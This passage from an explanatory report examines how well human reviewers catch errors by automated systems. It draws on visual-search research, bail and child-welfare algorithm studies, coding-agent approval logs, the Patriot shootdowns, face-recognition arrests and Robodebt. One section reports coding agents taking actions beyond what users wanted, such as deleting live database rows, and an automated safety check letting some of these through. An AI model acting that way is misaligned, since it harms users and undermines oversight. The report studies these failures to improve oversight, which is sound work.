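These remedies come from experiments in which the AI was often wrong. It was wrong on about 40 per cent of the 280 sentences in the fact-checking study and on half of the illegal posts in the reporting study. At work, errors are usually much rarer, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that this was mostly because people had become quicker to answer "nothing there", which also meant they gave fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart had mostly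 not got worse. In the terms used for the bank's reviewers, *d′* stays about the same, but the reviewers want more evidence before they block a freeze.

The effect also appears in professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When they read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

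The size of the effect may differ for bank reviewers, who read files instead of searching pictures. But the effect is another reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors at work than in experiments, and to expect that share to fall as a model improves.

Rare errors also make careful checking harder to reward. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become harder and more expensive as the system gets more reliable. Suppose a proper check of a freeze takes effort that the reviewer values at £1 and catches 60 per cent of wrong freezes. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each catch has to be at least £33 if 5 per cent of freezes are wrong, and at least £333 if only 0.5 per cent are.

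### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A seeded error is a proposal that the organisation knows is wrong and slips into the reviewer's ordinary queue. Because the organisation knows how many it planted, it can calculate the catch rate without finding every real mistake. Airports do this with X-ray scanners that add images of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags. The Anthropic experiment, which planted one command in each session, and the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues were also seeded-error tests.

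The bank could take old freezes that turned out to be wrong, change the names and dates, and add ten a week to the queue at random times. The account system must not carry out these freezes, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers have blocked 45 of the 100 test cases after ten weeks, the catch rate is 45 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 35 to 55. Ten cases from a single week would give only a very rough estimate. Comparing reviewers with each other, or Monday with Friday, would require several hundred cases.

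Seeding errors measures how reviewers perform during normal work, whereas the forced-error mode that Spain's AESIA recommends is for test environments. The bank should tell reviewers that it plants errors, partly so that they don't feel tricked, but not which cases are planted.

The seeds represent only the errors the bank knows about. If it learns of wrong freezes mainly through complaints, its seeds will resemble the cases of customers who complain. Unnoticed errors can't become seeds and are likely to be the hardest to catch, so the measured catch rate will tend to be too high. The bank can reduce this problem by drawing some seeds from the errors investigators find when they recheck a random sample of approved freezes.

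Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the model makes only one mistake in 1,000 freezes, adding ten seeds a week means that reviewers see 11 wrong freezes instead of one, and research on rare targets suggests that they will catch a larger share. The measured rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate before seeding began, but the improvement is a benefit for as long as seeding continues, particularly if reviewers learn straight after each decision whether they missed a seed.

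Planted errors help with motivation as well, because the bank can pay the bonus for catching them. If planted errors make up 2 per cent of the queue and real errors 0.5 per cent, the smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile falls from £333 to £67. But a reviewer who is paid only for catches has a reason to block anything doubtful, so the bank also needs to plant some freezes it knows to be correct and count how many of them the reviewer blocks.

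## What records and case reports from deployed systems show

An organisation that doesn't plant errors to test its reviewers has only its ordinary records to judge them by. The override and approval rates in those records don't show whether the reviewers were right.

Records often show the outcome for only one of the two choices. Suppose a bail judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new crime. An algorithm might have released a different 80. Comparing the two would require knowing how some of the 20 defendants in jail would have behaved if they had been released. Child-protection offices have a similar problem, because they may never learn what was happening in a home they decided not to investigate.

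### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the staff who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which calls the county should investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used county records to predict whether the authorities would later remove a child from home, or whether someone would call about the child again. If the removal score reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

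Some of these scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zeros for families who did have a relevant history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards. Among calls for which staff had seen similar scores, they compared those whose scores were correct, those whose scores should have been higher and those whose scores should have been lower. If staff had simply followed the scores they saw, they would have investigated all three groups equally often.

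Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often, whatever score the screen showed. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66 per cent of all calls that carried it.

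The outcomes of the investigations suggest that staff had good reasons to depart from the low scores. Of the families they investigated in the 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others. These figures cover only calls that staff chose to investigate, so they can't show how many children staff wrongly passed over.

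The study also doesn't show that anyone realised a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the score and judged each call on its merits would have produced much the same pattern. But staff didn't ignore the score altogether, and they seem to have used it as one piece of evidence among several. After the county introduced the tool, they investigated 71 per cent of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

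The call workers had plenty of other evidence, since they heard the caller's account and could open the county's original records, where the missing history was still visible. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a concern Bainbridge had earlier raised about the next generation of operators.

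The tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led them to stop opening the original records. A SHAP chart could have had either effect. It would have accurately shown how the false zeros contributed to the wrong score.

Staff don't always compensate when a tool's recommendations change. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that American immigration officers used, which recommended whether to detain or release people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. Their supervisors partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people.

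### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges could override it for any reason. They rejected 12 per cent of its release recommendations and 54 per cent of its detention recommendations.

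The researchers used the court's assignment of judges to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. Judges worked in shifts, so people arrested at about the same time and place were assigned a judge almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, but the strictest released just over 70 per cent of them and the most lenient more than 95 per cent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if everybody had been released.

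They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had decided alone and released the same share of defendants as a given judge. A judge may override the algorithm just to be more lenient, but with equal release rates, the comparison shows only whether the judge was better or worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

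On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's choices would have. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, but this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The overall misconduct rates also suggest that the judges did no better than random choice. Of the people they released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants, including those in jail. Taken literally, this means that the judges jailed people who were slightly safer than those they released. The estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the judges may also have done just as well as chance.

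The judges may have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues tried several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type by its cost to society. About nine in ten judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result could also depend on how they extended the line. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse.

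Override rates would not have helped the court find its better judges, because the stronger and weaker groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. The defendants in those overrides also looked similar across the two groups on everything the algorithm considered. Years of experience didn't distinguish the groups either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger one. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped to predict their results in the second half, so the difference between judges was not just luck.

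### What the better judges did with the same report

Every judge received a report containing the algorithm's scores and some information the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charge and signs of mental illness. Judges usually decided from this report before they spoke to the defendant. So the better judges seem to have made better use of the same kinds of information.

The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted much misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing about somebody else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while better judges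 gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

Better judges also required drug and alcohol conditions or supervision more often, so some of their advantage may come from preventing misconduct rather than from making better choices about whom to release. The researchers describe their evidence on all these causes as suggestive, and they couldn't measure individual judges precisely enough to be confident which ones were in the top 10 per cent.

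In both the hotline study and the bail study, people improved on the algorithm when they used relevant information it lacked. But extra information made many judges' decisions worse. A bank that lets reviewers read customers' messages would need to check that they respond to relevant content, such as the explanation of a house purchase, rather than to a customer's bad spelling.

Outside pressure can change how often judges follow an algorithm without improving their choices. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed many more recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little throughout.

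Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may make leniency less risky for the judge, who can point to the algorithm's advice if the person released commits a crime.

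### What the logs of coding agents record

Logs from coding agents cover far more decisions than court records, but they rarely identify the mistaken approvals. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of plans, perhaps partly because of how they divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, based on a language model's classification of decisions in about 400,000 sessions. A user who cares about the plan may have no opinion on a shell command. Users also object to plans on matters of taste, so neither the rejection rate nor the approval rate measures how often they catch mistakes.

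Many actions never reach a person for approval, so the approval rate covers only those that do. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point either turned off the permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Experienced users of AI agents approve everything automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns, a turn being the work an agent does between two messages from the user.

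Anthropic infers that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Not every interruption catches an error. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

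*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 agent sessions that programmers had chosen to publish. Researchers at Stanford University collected the logs independently of the companies that make the agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns but objected to its output in 45.7 per cent, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. A language model labelled the objections, and people who publish their sessions are probably not typical users. Still, the interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, and the many objections suggest people do much of their checking after the agent has finished.

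Checking an AI agent's work afterwards works reasonably well for code, because a programmer can discard a bad change before it becomes part of the project, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database or sent a password to a stranger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

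Developers in the survey who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. The survey can't show why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The sample was also not representative, since most participants came through social media posts and personal referrals.

### Harm in flagged sessions

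Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode, its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of these sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent under auto mode.

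These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag many attempts that auto mode then blocks, those harmless sessions will lower the auto mode percentage. The two modes could therefore be equally dangerous and still produce the published percentages.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 10 | 10 |
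| Flagged sessions (including those 10) | 159 | 417 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Users also choose which mode to use, so if they keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions will contain more harm however carefully people check. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because the testers and the software judged the same commands. Anthropic produced the figures itself, and nobody outside the company can recalculate them without the underlying sessions.

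The software did worse in a smaller test. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. An earlier version of auto mode let 17 per cent of them through, while blocking 0.4 per cent of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. Each of the 52 actions had been refused by an employee or flagged later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

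In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a proposed code change might overwrite part of the project's shared history, and the software has to infer whether the request covered that. The user knows what they meant, so an attentive human reviewer should be well placed to catch this kind of error.

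### Patriot missiles in 2003

Official inquiries and court cases describe individual failures in much more detail than logs do. They can establish that oversight failed in a particular way, but not how often it fails that way, because inquiries usually follow a disaster and nobody holds one when a reviewer prevents a mistake. The main things to look for in the cases below are what the reviewers could see, how long they had, whether they could refuse, and what went wrong.

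In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border and killed both of its crew. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software used broad criteria meant to cover missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

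The crew saw that classification on their screen. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification system had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of what was flying nearby.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have held their fire, but if the software had been right, they might have been killed. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because the Tornado was about to change course. It also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and not on identifying false alarms.

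On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but almost everything in the sky during the war was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

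The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. It recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would not have helped the first crew much, because nothing they could see contradicted the software.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Police in Detroit had far more time before they arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, for stealing watches from a shop. According to court records from his 2021 lawsuit against the city, the Michigan State Police ran an image from the shop's security camera through face-recognition software in March 2019, and the software matched it to an old driving-licence photo of Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

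The detective could see a poor image of the thief, Williams's licence photo and a report warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The police did not have to act on the match, and they had ten months to investigate it. They could have asked where Williams was during the theft.

Instead, they sought confirmation from a security contractor, who picked Williams from a set of six photos. She hadn't seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The software had already picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in that video, so her choice added very little independent evidence. A magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. Several people had taken part in the decision, but they all relied on that one resemblance. The AI Act's two-person rule for such matches might not have prevented this error, because two officers comparing the same pair of faces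 could easily have agreed.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a similar sequence, in which a robbery victim picked her photo after a face-recognition match. The officers who came to her door could see that she was eight months pregnant, which contradicted the identification. According to her lawsuit, the police had no indication that the robber was pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

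In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition match. The settlement also addresses what failed in his case by barring police from showing a suspect's photo to a witness after a match until they have other evidence linking the person to the crime.

The settlement also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Without such audits, it is hard to know how common these arrests are, because defendants may learn little about the search that led to them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court had to order prosecutors to give a defendant details of the software and the search.

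### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people who mostly didn't owe the money claimed. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared while receiving benefits.

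Suppose someone was unemployed for half a year and then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. They earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. They correctly declared no income while unemployed, but the averaging made it look as though they had hidden $1,000 in each of those fortnights.

Anyone checking the file could see the yearly total and the person's declarations, but needed payslips or bank records to discover the mistake. Staff had previously been able to get pay records from employers, but under Robodebt the government expected recipients to produce the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. Recipients initially had 21 days to respond, and if they didn't, the online system used the average. Some never received the letter because it went to an old address.

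Staff who did notice problems had little power to stop them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission that she had repeatedly warned her superiors about wrong debts, without success. The scheme also left people out of most individual decisions. Before it began, the government checked about 20,000 cases a year, but at one point under the scheme it was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

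Appeals worked for individuals but didn't stop the scheme. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other recipients couldn't easily use them. A bank would make the same error if it lifted mistaken account freezes one at a time without looking for a common cause.

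In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the same court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The main fault was the averaging method itself, so a reviewer who faithfully applied the rules to each file would still have approved incorrect debts. Only someone with authority over the whole scheme could have stopped them. According to the royal commission, government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but officials went ahead.
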